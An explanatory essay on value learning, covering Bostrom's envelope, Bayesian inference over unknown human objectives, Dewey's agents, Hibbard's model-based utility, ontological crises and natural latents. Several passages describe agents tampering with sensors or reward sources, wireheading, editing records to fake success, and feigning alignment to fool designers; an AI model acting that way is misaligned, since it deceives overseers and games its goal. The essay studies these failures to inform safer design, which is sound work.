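# Designing agents whose goal is an unknown human objective

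## What it means for an agent's goal to refer to an unknown human objective

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The designer usually fixes the goal in advance as a score for the agent to maximize, such as points in a video game or parcels delivered per hour. In some proposed designs, the agent's goal is instead to bring about whatever a certain person or group wants. The agent isn't told what that is, so it has to work it out from what people do and say. Researchers have proposed several versions since about 2011, including value learners and assistance games, because they doubt that anyone could write down what people want fully enough for a very capable machine to pursue it safely.

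*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives the example of a machine whose task is to rid a human body of cancerous cells without harming the patient. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people as test subjects. The paper also discusses a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a simple system to recognize happy faces and voices, then build a powerful machine that produces as many of them as it can. The machine would score best by manufacturing vast numbers of cheap animatronic dolls that set off the recognizer, a flaw Hibbard later acknowledged. Adding restrictions blocks particular methods but leaves the machine with the goal of maximizing the count. If the designer requires that the emotions come from real people, the machine drugs people, and if the designer forbids drugs, it stimulates the pleasure centres of their brains.

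Soares instead proposes adding a level of indirection. Nobody can write a rule by hand that picks out cats in a video, but programmers can train a system to do it. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a similar hope for human values. Machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis in an enormous space, so perhaps it could use human behaviour to find an explicit utility function (a function that gives every outcome a number, higher for better), which the machine would then maximize.

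### Knowing what people want and having it as a goal

Soares argues that a machine could be intelligent enough to understand what its designers meant and still not do it. He compares this to humans and natural selection. People have learned that sex is pleasurable because the pleasure led to reproduction, but this knowledge has not changed what they want or led them to conclude that contraception is abhorrent.

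The same gap can exist in a machine because these agents use a model of the world to predict the outcome of each action and a separate rule to rank those outcomes. Facts about human wishes go into the model. An agent that ranks outcomes by the number of animatronic dolls can correctly predict that its designers would be horrified without changing its ranking. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* points out that an agent with a permanently wrong goal would still try to learn what people want, for instance to fool them into thinking it was on their side. The post describes learning the human utility function as the easy step and optimizing it as the hard one.

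*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* observes that developers begin by training current systems on a vast amount of human writing, so the systems need to grasp concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early. The essay also grants that a system can understand these concepts without being motivated by them. A model's good answers to ethics questions are evidence that it has the concepts, but much weaker evidence that the concepts govern what it does.

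### Bostrom's envelope

If understanding does not produce the right goal, the designer has to put the reference to human wishes into the goal itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a simple example in *Superintelligence* (2014). Someone writes a description of some values and seals it in an envelope. The designers then give a machine the single final goal of realizing those values, whatever they are, as fully as possible. The machine cannot look inside the envelope, but it can guess at the contents from what it knows about the author and about people in general, give each guess a probability, and act on those probabilities.

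Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, adds that such a machine would have little incentive to harm people while it was still learning what values were on the sheet, because it would think it fairly probable that harming them went against those values. This reassurance depends on the machine's guesses. If it thought the sheet's author most likely cared only about paperclips, it would pursue paperclips even if that harmed people.

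The agent's goal stays fixed as it learns. Learning, in a line of Bostrom's that Petersen quotes, "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal." Petersen stresses this because to learn is to correct oneself against some standard. If an agent corrects what looked like a final goal, one that it pursues for its own sake, then the standard it used was its final goal all along. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, always had the goal of winning. It learned to value its queen only because having a queen usually helps to win, and it will sacrifice the queen when that wins the game. Reinforcement learning in general works this way. The agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, the reward. Its estimates of which actions lead to reward improve, but the function that determines the reward stays the same. The machine with the envelope also has one fixed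 goal, and is unusual only in that it doesn't know at first what that goal is.

The designer still has to write a goal, or at least the description that picks out the envelope. Petersen, following Bostrom, calls this description the value criterion, and proposals for it differ a good deal. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, lists several. One is whatever people are talking about when they use a certain word. Another is whatever a virtual copy of a particular person would report as his value function, given a lot of computing power and the ability to make further copies of himself. A third, which Bostrom named the "Hail Mary", is whatever some other AI elsewhere in the universe values. Petersen mentions a more down-to-earth criterion, what humans would find most rewarding, which the agent would infer from their behaviour, coaching and self-reports.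 "What the person wants" is shorthand for some such criterion, and choosing a different one gives the agent a different goal.

An agent with such a goal also uses feedback differently from a reinforcement learner. *Superintelligence 21* describes an owner who repeatedly calls various actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to care about hearing the word as often as possible, in which case tricking the owner into saying it would work as well as earning it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something hidden, so it gains nothing from a trick that makes the evidence less reliable. One participant in the group's discussion objected that the training examples fit both readings equally well, so the machine might just as easily learn to force people to say the word. The reply was that this problem should not arise if the machine's own model treats the word as a sign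 of something else it cares about. That seems right, but the examples cannot make the machine treat the word this way, so somebody has to build it to do so.

### A template for acting on an unknown objective

The designs share a mathematical core. The latent objective, θ, is what the person wants, treated as a hidden quantity. Each possible value of θ has its own utility function, and the agent assigns a probability to each value. The agent's evidence is its interaction history, which *Value learners & wireheading* defines as the agent's observations and actions since its origin. A policy is a rule that maps any such history to a next action.

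If the agent knew θ, ordinary decision theory would do. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) sets out the standard rule. For each possible state of the world, multiply the probability of that state by the utility of taking the action in it, and add up the products. The sum is the expected utility of the action, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum. When θ is unknown, the agent works out an expected utility under each candidate and averages the results, giving more weight to the more probable candidates:

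best action = the action a that maximizes Σ_θ P(θ | evidence) × (expected utility of a under θ)

Petersen describes a machine that is 3% confident in one utility function, U₁, and 17% confident in another, U₂. Its working estimate of utility is the sum of all the candidate functions, each weighted by the machine's confidence in it, or 0.03U₁ + 0.17U₂ + ⋯.

The weight P(θ | evidence) is the posterior, the agent's belief once it has taken the evidence into account. It comes from Bayes' rule:

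P(θ | evidence) = P(evidence | θ) × P(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(evidence | θ′) × P(θ′)

Here P(θ) is the prior, the agent's belief before it sees any evidence. P(evidence | θ) is the likelihood, the assumed probability of the evidence if θ were the true objective. The denominator sums over all the candidates so that the posteriors add up to one.

The designer has to supply the set of candidate objectives, the prior over them, and the likelihood. An agent can learn how its actions affect the world by watching what happens, but it cannot learn these three things the same way, because without them it has no rule for treating an observation as evidence about θ. This holds across quite different designs. In the assistance games of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), for example, a robot receives reward according to the human's reward function, which it does not know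 at first, and it too needs some account of what the human's actions indicate about that function.

### Tea or coffee

Take a household robot with two candidates: the person prefers tea, or the person prefers coffee. The designer sets an even prior, 0.5 for each. One morning the person has a choice of both and takes tea. The designer has assumed that someone who prefers tea takes it with probability 0.8, and that someone who prefers coffee takes tea with probability 0.2, since people sometimes fancy a change. Then

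P(prefers tea | took tea) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The next morning the robot has to bring one cup. Let the preferred drink be worth 1 and the other 0. Bringing tea has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and bringing coffee has 0.2, so the robot brings tea.

The designer might instead assume that the person is a considerate guest who usually leaves their favorite drink for others. The likelihoods are then swapped, so someone who prefers tea takes it with probability 0.2, and someone who prefers coffee takes tea with probability 0.8. The same calculation gives a posterior of 0.2 for tea, so the robot brings coffee, even though the person took tea in both cases.

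Observing the person on more mornings does not resolve the robots' disagreement. Each further cup of tea multiplies the odds by four, towards tea for the robot with the original likelihoods and towards coffee for the robot with the swapped ones. After five cups, treating the mornings as independent, both robots are nearly certain of opposite conclusions, each at odds of 1,024 to 1. If the designer had set both likelihoods at 0.5, no number of cups would have changed the robot's odds. A likelihood for human behaviour is a human model, and the usual choice, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people pick better options more often but do not always pick the best.

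The averaging matters as well. Suppose the robot can also bring a tray with both drinks, worth 0.9 under either candidate because the person slightly dislikes waste. With a posterior of 0.8 for tea, the tray beats the cup of tea by 0.9 to 0.8. A robot that simply acted on its likeliest candidate would have brought tea. One member of the *Superintelligence 21* discussion thought this a point against averaging: people who infer someone's goal settle on the likeliest one, he said, and an agent that mixes several may end up serving none of them well. He has a case where half-measures are worthless. But the template does not force half-measures on anyone. If the tray were worth only 0.5 under each candidate, the robot would bring tea. (The example puts both candidates on one scale from 0 to 1 by fiat, and real candidates do not come with a common scale.)

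The prior can also determine which candidate objective the agent favors. Soares imagines training data in which happy human beings get high ratings and suffering ones get low ratings. The data fit both the candidate on which happy people are valuable and the candidate on which human-shaped things that proclaim happiness are valuable. If the data don't include a doll with a low rating, the two candidates can have exactly the same likelihood, so the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds. Soares worries that the learner would favor the second candidate, since it may be the simplest generalization. If the designer leaves an objective out of the set of candidates, its prior probability is zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it.

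Uncertainty about θ affects learning only if some observation could reduce it. Arbital's *Moral uncertainty* describes an agent whose utility function is U₁ or U₂ depending on how a coin landed inside a sealed box, which explosives have since destroyed. Because the agent can never find out, it behaves from then on as if it had the fixed utility function 0.5U₁ + 0.5U₂. Where evidence is available, learning should end at what Yudkowsky (2017), in *Ideal target*, calls the "ideal target". This is the value of the utility function in the actual world, or else its expected value after the agent has updated on all the evidence it could get. The two should be nearly the same if the likelihood is sound and evidence is plentiful. They differ for the second robot if the person it lives with prefers tea and regularly takes it, because all the evidence it could get would lead it to coffee, even though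 its goal refers to what the person wants.

### Where today's language models stand

Developers do not build today's language models as explicit agents of this kind. A language model has no list of candidate utility functions from its designers and does not choose its words by computing expected utilities over such a list. Petersen reports that Bostrom himself called the full value-learning agent "wildly computationally intractable".

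One component of the template, the likelihood, is nevertheless in wide use. In preference training, developers adjust a model towards outputs that people rate more highly. They assume a likelihood, which is the probability that a rater picks one output over another given a score for each. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes learning a reward function from the user's feedback, then training a policy with reinforcement learning to optimize it. In the usual form of the method, developers keep only the function that best fits the ratings, whereas the template would keep a posterior over many. The policy then optimizes that one function as if it were θ and does not hedge against other candidates.

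## Defining utility over everything the agent observes

The designer must first decide what the utility function takes as input. People care about outcomes, such as whether a room is clean, but a machine has only camera images, sounds, messages and a record of its own actions. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) compares three agents whose goals are based on this data. The first maximizes a reward signal, the second maximizes a fixed function of its whole history, and the third maximizes an average of many such functions, weighted by the evidence for each.

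### Maximizing reward

Dewey starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of a reinforcement learning agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses actions that maximize expected reward. Hibbard (2011) notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that Hutter proved both that AIXI is optimal and that no computer could run it. AIXI therefore serves as a theoretical description of what an extremely capable reward-seeker would do.

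The agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation, which includes a number, the reward. In slightly simplified notation, Dewey's reward maximizer follows this rule:

next action = the action a that maximizes Σ_H P(H | h, a) × (r_k + ⋯ + r_m)

Here h is the history of actions and observations so far, k is the current step, and m is the last step the agent plans for. H is a complete history up to step m that begins with h and action a and continues with one possible sequence of later observations and actions. P(H | h, a) is the probability the agent assigns to that continuation if it takes action a now, and r_k to r_m are the rewards in H from step k onward. This is the ordinary expected-utility rule, with the total reward in each possible future as the utility.

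The source of the rewards doesn't appear in this formula. The designers may plan to reward the agent whenever it does something they like, and the agent will do what they like as long as that is the best way to collect rewards. Dewey argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent would find a better way, which is to take control of the source of the rewards. *Universal agents and utility functions* pictures AIXI in front of a screen displaying some bars. AIXI tries to raise the bars as high as it can by any available means, and it cannot connect them to any pattern in its environment.

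Later critics have objected that this is wrong about reinforcement learning in general. Dewey's formula describes a machine that predicts its future rewards and plans to maximize them. In practice, rewards during training strengthen whatever computation produced the rewarded action, and the finished system may pursue something else and never represent reward. If that is right, Dewey's conclusion applies to agents that plan by his formula, but not to every system trained with rewards. His conclusion still gives a designer who wants an explicit planner a good reason to look for a different formula.

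### Maximizing a function of the whole history

Dewey's second agent, the observation-utility maximizer, has a single number in place of the summed rewards:

next action = the action a that maximizes Σ_H P(H | h, a) × U(H)

The other symbols mean what they did before. U is an observation-utility function, which the designer fixes in advance. It takes a complete history of actions and observations and returns a utility. The agent chooses between the futures it is considering by applying U to them, and it receives no reward from outside.

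If utility depends on what the agent observes, the agent could put a screen in front of its own camera and show itself whatever scores best. Dewey argues that a well-made U gives it no reason to. The agent's history includes its decision to fetch the screen, the movements of its arm, and the moment when the view changed, so U can give that history a low value however good the final images look.

Suppose a robot's job is to have a room clean by evening. If it cleans, the room will be clean with probability 0.8. If it does nothing, the room will be clean with probability 0.3, because someone else may tidy up. The robot can also cover its camera with a photograph of a clean room.

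A reward maximizer that receives 1 whenever the evening's image shows a clean room expects 0.8 from cleaning and 1 from covering the camera with a photograph of a clean room, so it covers the camera. Suppose the robot instead maximizes the expected value of U(H), the probability that the room is clean given everything in its history H. If it cleans and leaves the camera alone, the image will be accurate, so U will be 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, for an expected value of 0.8. If it covers the camera, the image will always show a clean room, but H will also record that the robot put a photograph there. The image is then no evidence about the room, so U is 0.3, the chance that somebody else tidied up. The robot therefore cleans.

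The improvement comes from the particular U, not from the form of the agent. If U(H) were 1 whenever the last image showed a clean room, the observation-utility maximizer would cover its camera too. Hibbard describes a similar result by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who gave several types of agent access to a "delusion box" that could alter their observations. They argued that even an agent with no reward signal, trying only to reach a goal defined by its observations, would choose to use the box. In their set-up, the agent's settings for the box are part of its action, so a utility function that also took account of actions could have given lower utility to histories in which the agent deluded itself.

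A good U must therefore account for how the sensors work and what can go wrong with them. In the example, the designer needed to know that a covered camera gives no information about the room, and that the room is clean anyway 30% of the time. This is easy with one camera and one photograph, but a robot in an ordinary house could also switch off the lights, push the mess out of view, or persuade a guest to report that the house is clean. U must assign a sensible value to every history in which something like this happens.

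### Histories that stop early

U must also assign a value to histories that break off. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) encountered this problem in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* when they extended AIXI to general utility functions with full mathematical rigour, which they believe nobody had done before. AIXI's beliefs combine the predictions of a vast collection of programs. Some of these programs stop making predictions, and no algorithm can find and remove them all. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the history ends there, meaning that the agent dies.

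In an example from the paper, an agent can take a reward of 1 or try for a reward of 2 at every step, but each attempt at 2 has an even chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The reward at the first step is multiplied by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on. Always taking 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ⋯ = 1, while always trying for 2 is worth 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + ⋯ = 2/3, so the agent does better by always taking 1.

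This calculation gives every step after death a value of zero, and that choice affects what the agent does. If 3 is subtracted from every reward, the options pay −2 and −1. The dangerous option is then worth −1/3 and beats playing safe, which is worth −2, because an early end spares the agent further losses. Wyeth and Hutter mention earlier work on this suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards. With a general U, the designer has to decide what an interrupted history is worth. Wyeth and Hutter also develop an alternative that treats the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next and in effect scores an interrupted history by its worst possible continuation. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

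### Averaging over candidate utility functions

An observation-utility maximizer still needs somebody to write down the right U. Dewey's third agent, the value learner, has a pool of candidate utility functions instead, and replaces U(H) with an average over the pool:

next action = the action a that maximizes Σ_H P(H | h, a) × Σ_U U(H) × P(U | H)

The inner sum runs over every candidate utility function U in the pool. U(H) is the utility that U assigns to the history H, and P(U | H) is the posterior probability of U after the agent has observed all of H. The agent is now uncertain about both what will happen and how valuable it would be, and the formula uses a separate probability distribution for each.

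The agent judges each future by the belief it would hold at the end of that future, H, rather than by its current belief, h. This makes it worthwhile to find things out. Suppose the cleaning robot comes across papers spread over the floor. It gives probability 0.6 to the candidate on which the owner wants them tidied away and 0.4 to the one on which the owner wants them left alone. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so tidying straight away is worth 0.6 and leaving the papers 0.4. The robot can also ask the owner, which reduces the value by 0.1 under either candidate because it interrupts the owner.

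If the designer has written P(U | H) so that an answer settles the matter, the robot always becomes certain of one candidate after asking and takes the best action under it. Asking has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the robot asks. If it instead scored those futures with its present weights of 0.6 and 0.4, tidying would look no better after a "yes" than before, and asking would only lower its expected utility by 0.1. The same thing happens if the designer has written P(U | H) so that spoken answers carry no information about the owner's wishes. In both cases the robot tidies the papers away without asking, with a 0.4 chance of being wrong by its own estimate.

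The designer of a value learner has to supply a pool of utility functions on a common scale, at least one of them acceptable. Each U in the pool has to deal sensibly with sensors, tampering and interrupted histories. The designer also has to supply P(U | H), which determines what counts as evidence about the goal. According to Dewey, a value learner can maximize any initially unknown utility function provided that its designers give it "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function." He also claims that a well-behaved P(U | H) prevents the agent from deliberately raising the probability of a convenient candidate.

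### Objections from the time

Dewey showed that any agent can be written as an observation-utility maximizer. For an agent A, let U(H) be 1 if every action in H is the one A would have taken and 0 otherwise. The agent that maximizes U behaves exactly like A. One reader complained that this was a cheat because A still makes all the choices inside U, and the construction is indeed useless for engineering. But it shows that we can't infer anything about a machine's behaviour from the fact that it is an observation-utility maximizer. Both the robot that covers its camera and the one that cleans fit the description. Dewey's formula can only help if the designer chooses a good utility function.

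Curt Welch raised a different objection in an online discussion that Tyler (2011) opened under the paper's title, *Learning What to Value*. He argued that any real observation-utility maximizer must contain hardware that calculates the value of each future. The rest of the machine works to maximize that hardware's output, so in his view the machine is a reward maximizer, and a clever enough one will realize that it can tamper with the calculation. Such tampering is an example of wireheading, a term that comes from experiments in which rats neglected to eat so that they could stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains.

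Dewey replied to this kind of criticism that a reward maximizer predicts what its rewarder will send and tries to influence it, while an observation-utility maximizer evaluates possible futures with its current U. If the cleaning robot considers rewriting U so that every history scores 1, its current U gives that future a value of only 0.3, because the rewritten robot would have no reason to clean. The robot therefore has no motive to make the change.

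That seems right about the agent's motive, but it assumes that the hardware really does compute U, and Dewey's formula has no term for the hardware. In the formula, the agent sits outside the world and exchanges actions and observations with it, whereas a real robot's processor is a physical object in the world that the robot could damage by accident. Tyler thought it made some difference to put the evaluating part inside the agent, because the designer can then wire the goal in directly instead of leaving the agent to work it out from a reward signal. He still expected machines like Dewey's to wirehead unless their designers took special care.

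Welch also doubted that anyone could build a machine that predicts every possible history many steps ahead. Tyler answered that the machine only needs to predict its own sense data, can predict abstractions rather than raw images, and can treat habitual sequences of actions as single choices. Welch replied that a machine cannot fully predict its sense data without predicting the physics of its surroundings, and that no machine that fits in a cluttered room could predict where a bouncing ball will be in twenty seconds. Tyler's shortcuts would make the calculation more practical, but it would then only approximate Dewey's formula, and his argument about tampering depends on the agent noticing details such as a photograph in front of the lens.

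The most lasting objection is that the formulas leave out the hard part, which is specifying U and P(U | H). *Universal agents and utility functions* says "we can just define" a utility function that ties the agent to real patterns in its environment, then acknowledges that these words cover up the really hard question. Welch's own suggestion for a value learner illustrates the difficulty. He proposed putting sensors in people's brains to read their reward signals and broadcasting the readings to robots, which would try to maximize some combined measure. He immediately saw that the robots could block the real signals or send themselves fake ones. To prevent this, P(U | H) would have to distinguish a genuine reading from a forged one, just as U has to distinguish a clean room from a photograph of one.

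Dewey's approach at least gives these questions a definite place. A reward maximizer has nowhere to put an assumption about which observations are evidence of what people want, so its designers can't correct that assumption even if they know it is wrong. The bigger problem is that every U must contain a theory of the world before the agent has observed anything. A capable agent would soon learn a much better theory in order to make predictions, and Hibbard proposed defining utility in terms of that learned model instead.

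## Defining utility over the agent's learned model of the world

In Hibbard's 2012 proposal, the agent first learns a model of the world and then applies its utility function to what the model contains. The designer doesn't have to foresee every way the agent could manipulate its own sensors, because a good model will include them. But the designer has to describe what people care about in a way that lets the agent find it in a model nobody has seen yet.

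### From history to model to utility

The agent begins with its history so far, h, and looks for the program that best explains it. A program does well if it makes the observations in h probable and if it is short. In slightly simplified notation:

q = the program that maximizes P(h | q) × 2^(−length of q)

AIXI averages over all the programs that fit its history, whereas this agent chooses the most probable one, q, as its model of the world. The model tracks hidden states, which are facts the agent does not observe directly, such as whether the room behind a closed door is clean.

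The designer has written a specification in advance, for example "the room is clean", and the agent searches q for the part that fits it. With a match in hand, the agent can give a utility u(z) to any sequence of hidden states z. The utility of a complete history H is then an average over the sequences that might lie behind it:

U(H) = Σ_z P(z | H, q) × u(z)

P(z | H, q) is the model's probability that the hidden states followed the sequence z, given H. The agent chooses actions to maximize the expected value of U(H), as an observation-utility maximizer does.

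The designer of the cleaning robot, for example, no longer has to work out in advance what a covered camera reveals about the room. The robot learns a model with one hidden variable for the state of the room and another for whatever is in front of the lens. Because covering the lens changes only the second variable, it adds nothing to the robot's utility, so the robot cleans the room instead.

Hibbard (2013) explains his own behaviour in the same way in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He does not become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that he would stop valuing his health and family, and he cares about them now.

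### Why the agent leaves its observations alone

Hibbard was responding to Ring and Orseau, who argued in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) that three of the four agents they considered would use the delusion box to replace their incoming observations. One of the three earns a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it would program the box to produce a sequence it can predict.

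In Hibbard's second example, the agent also scores points for prediction, but it has to predict a variable in the environment instead of its own input. The variable behaves like a coin that someone tosses every fourth step and then leaves on a table. An agent that watches the table guesses the toss, sees how the coin landed, and is right for the next three steps, so its average score is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.875. An agent that feeds itself false observations cannot change the coin and never finds out how it landed, so it guesses at every step and averages 0.5. The agent therefore has a reason not to tamper with its observations.

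Hibbard gives two such examples and no general proof. The argument also depends on the agent needing new information from the world. In the coin version, the agent has to look only on the step when somebody tosses the coin, and it could watch false images during the other three steps without losing a point. In a deterministic world that the agent had modelled exactly, it would never need to look again, because it could calculate every hidden state from the model. Falsifying its observations would then neither raise nor lower its utility. This does no harm if the model is exact, but if the agent is wrong about that, it has no motive to keep collecting the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

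Hibbard grants that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that agents with bad models have much simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair point about models that predict badly, but a model can predict very well and still contain nothing that corresponds to what the designer specified.

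### Matching a specification to the model

The difficulty of the matching step depends on what the designer already knows about the environment. A designer who programmed the environment, as in a toy example, can name the variable directly in the utility function, so no matching is needed. A designer who knows the general layout of the world but not the details can describe a variable by its role, for example as what the camera shows when nobody has interfered with it. A designer who has no idea what form the model will take cannot describe the variable. Hibbard accepts that specifications are prior assumptions about the environment, so his approach cannot work in an arbitrary one. He expects it to work for agents built to act in the physical world, since people already know a good deal about that world.

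One example of a specification is "John Smith is healthy". To use it, the agent has to find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith, and then a property of that thing that corresponds to health. The procedure fails if nothing in the model matches or if more than one thing does.

A very detailed model could easily track every cell in John Smith's body without having a variable for his health. A model could also easily contain several candidates for that variable: an absence of symptoms, normal test results, a long life expectancy, and a note in his medical file that he is well. These mostly agree in the data from which the agent learned, but they can diverge once it acts, because it could suppress the symptoms with drugs or edit the file. If the agent matches "healthy" to the file, it can achieve its goal by editing the file without improving his health, which is the same problem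 as a robot that covers its own camera.

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason to doubt that designers will always be able to inspect the model and choose the right match by hand. Engineers largely designed the model inside a self-driving car of that period, with its roads, signs and cyclists, so they could understand it. He contrasts it with an imagined company whose central server talks to everyone through a personal device and learns a model of all of human society. Nobody designed that model and nobody could understand it as a whole, so a designer could not search it for the right variable. This problem gets worse as such models improve. Hibbard also came to think that people cannot adequately describe their values with any set of rules, and that a machine should instead learn those values statistically from people.

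### When a better model replaces the old one

Even a correct match may not last. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that improves its ontology, the set of things and states that its model contains. The agent has been taught classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, a goal its designer defined in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so it can no longer work out the utility of anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

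His remedy is to translate the goal. Let U be the utility function on states of the old model, and let φ be a map that takes each state s of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. Then:

new utility of s = Σ_r φ(r | s) × U(r)

where r runs over the states of the old model. To find φ, de Blanc looks at the same time for a second map that runs the other way, and tries to make each model able to simulate the other. Take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, predict there what some action would do, and translate the result back. The answer should be as close as possible to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree on what the agent will see. A computer search adjusts both maps to reduce the total mismatch.

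De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten searches matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It divided the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would expect.

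The ends of the corridor were easy to map because the agent can see them. Suppose its goal had instead been to stand on the third of the four squares. That square was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, but in the longer corridor these descriptions pick out different squares. De Blanc's map gives a utility of 1 to the new fourth square and about 0.5 to the new third, so the agent would stand one step from the right end. If the designer had been counting from the left, this is the wrong square, and the agent couldn't tell from either model.

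De Blanc says that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This overstates the method's accuracy in the five-square corridor, where the round trip returns an agent that starts on the middle square to that square with a probability of only 0.28. He acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, applies only to models with a finite number of states, and needs too much computation for large ones.

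### Values that refer to a person's own model

De Blanc's agent has both models available, but when a machine is supposed to serve a person, the old model is in the person's head, and nobody can write it out as a table of states. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that this is the main conceptual obstacle to giving a machine human values. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, all of which they infer from light and sound. Statisticians call such things latent variables, meaning quantities that are not observed directly but that a model uses to explain observations. People care about the actual values of these variables, not only about their own estimates. For example, someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even though they may never find out.

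Yet the variables belong to the person's model and may not correspond to anything in the world. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy, and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. It is hard to say what a machine should do for this person if there are no ghosts.

A machine that adopts the person's model will understand the goal but may predict badly, while a machine that uses its own, better model may lack the variables the goal refers to. Hibbard's agent uses its own model, q, selected for how well and how briefly it explains observations. These criteria do not favour a model with a variable for health. Giving the machine a perfect model would not solve this problem, because the flaws are in the person's concepts, which the machine is supposed to serve.

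If a person wants to keep ghosts happy and there are no ghosts, the machine can set that wish aside and pursue the person's other wishes, provided ghosts are a minor concern. This works less well for somebody who is honest, works hard and spares their relatives only to please the ghosts of their ancestors. Such a person would presumably form new values after losing the belief, and a capable machine might predict them. But the person might not trust their own first reaction, and might want a good deal of time and help before anyone treated it as what they really wanted.

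Others would give up on translation and have the machine use whichever model the person would, on reflection, trust to keep track of the things they care about. Similarly, a person with depression does not need a good theory of depression to recognize that an experienced psychiatrist understands it better than they do. They can accept treatment without first converting the psychiatrist's theory into their own terms. This approach would settle the ghost question by the person's own standards, but the designer still has to say what those standards are, and they are no easier to observe than the person's values.

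Today's language models use the word "healthy" competently, so perhaps the designer could write the specification in English and leave the machine to find what it refers to. One difficulty is checking that the machine has found the right thing. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that developers often test language models with exams written for people. A few questions can show that a student understands a concept because people tend to misunderstand it in familiar ways, which the questions catch. A model that misunderstands the concept in a way no person would can pass the same exam. Even if the model understood the word perfectly, the designer would still have to connect that understanding to u(z) to make it part of the agent's goal.

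### Concepts that carry over between models

There is also evidence that the matching problem is less severe in practice than these arguments suggest. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that babies learn new words from a few examples, which they could do only if they had already picked out most of the likely meanings. Neural networks seem to represent many concepts that people recognize, and different networks seem to arrive at similar ones. The paper gives conditions that guarantee one agent's concept has a counterpart in another's model.

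Suppose that a person and a machine make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The person explains them with a latent variable Λ, and the machine with a possibly quite different one, Λ′. Each of these variables accounts for everything that connects the two parts, so that anyone who knew its value could learn nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. For the person's variable, this condition (mediation) is:

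P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The person's variable also satisfies redundancy if either part of the world alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, any large enough portion is sufficient to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion give no information about the details of a distant portion.

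Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ is a natural latent, then any latent variable Λ′ the machine uses determines Λ. Λ′ must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and this includes Λ because each part determines Λ by itself. This redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. The machine could use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent variable, so the person can be sure of a translation only if Λ can be worked out from either one alone. The results hold approximately when the conditions do.

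For de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent, the theorem means that the quantum model can look nothing like the classical one and still have variables that determine the temperature. The two models must make the same predictions about separate portions of the gas, and the quantum model's variables must explain what the portions have in common. Requiring equal predictions is restrictive, since people want a capable machine partly because it predicts better than they do, but the models need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. The theorem guarantees that the machine's variables contain the information, but an engineer who wants to use that information in Hibbard's formula still has to find those variables inside the model.

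John Smith's health looks like a less promising candidate for a natural latent than temperature. If X₁ is the state of his heart and X₂ the state of his liver, neither one is enough to determine whether he is healthy. Other observations might work better, but Wentworth and Lorell state that a natural latent does not always exist.

*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, complains that work on natural latents keeps studying gases, dogs and trees and very rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness, which are closer to what people would want a machine to care about. One reader doubted that even "chair" would qualify, because stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats are united by the fact that a person can sit on them. Another reader proposed honesty as a test case. An ant trap deceives ants into carrying poison home, but people don't call the person who sets it dishonest, since they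 don't think of themselves as communicating with ants. The reader worried that a far more capable machine might have a concept of honesty that fits everything people say about it but doesn't apply to the machine's own dealings with people.

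## Setting up an assistance game between a person and a machine

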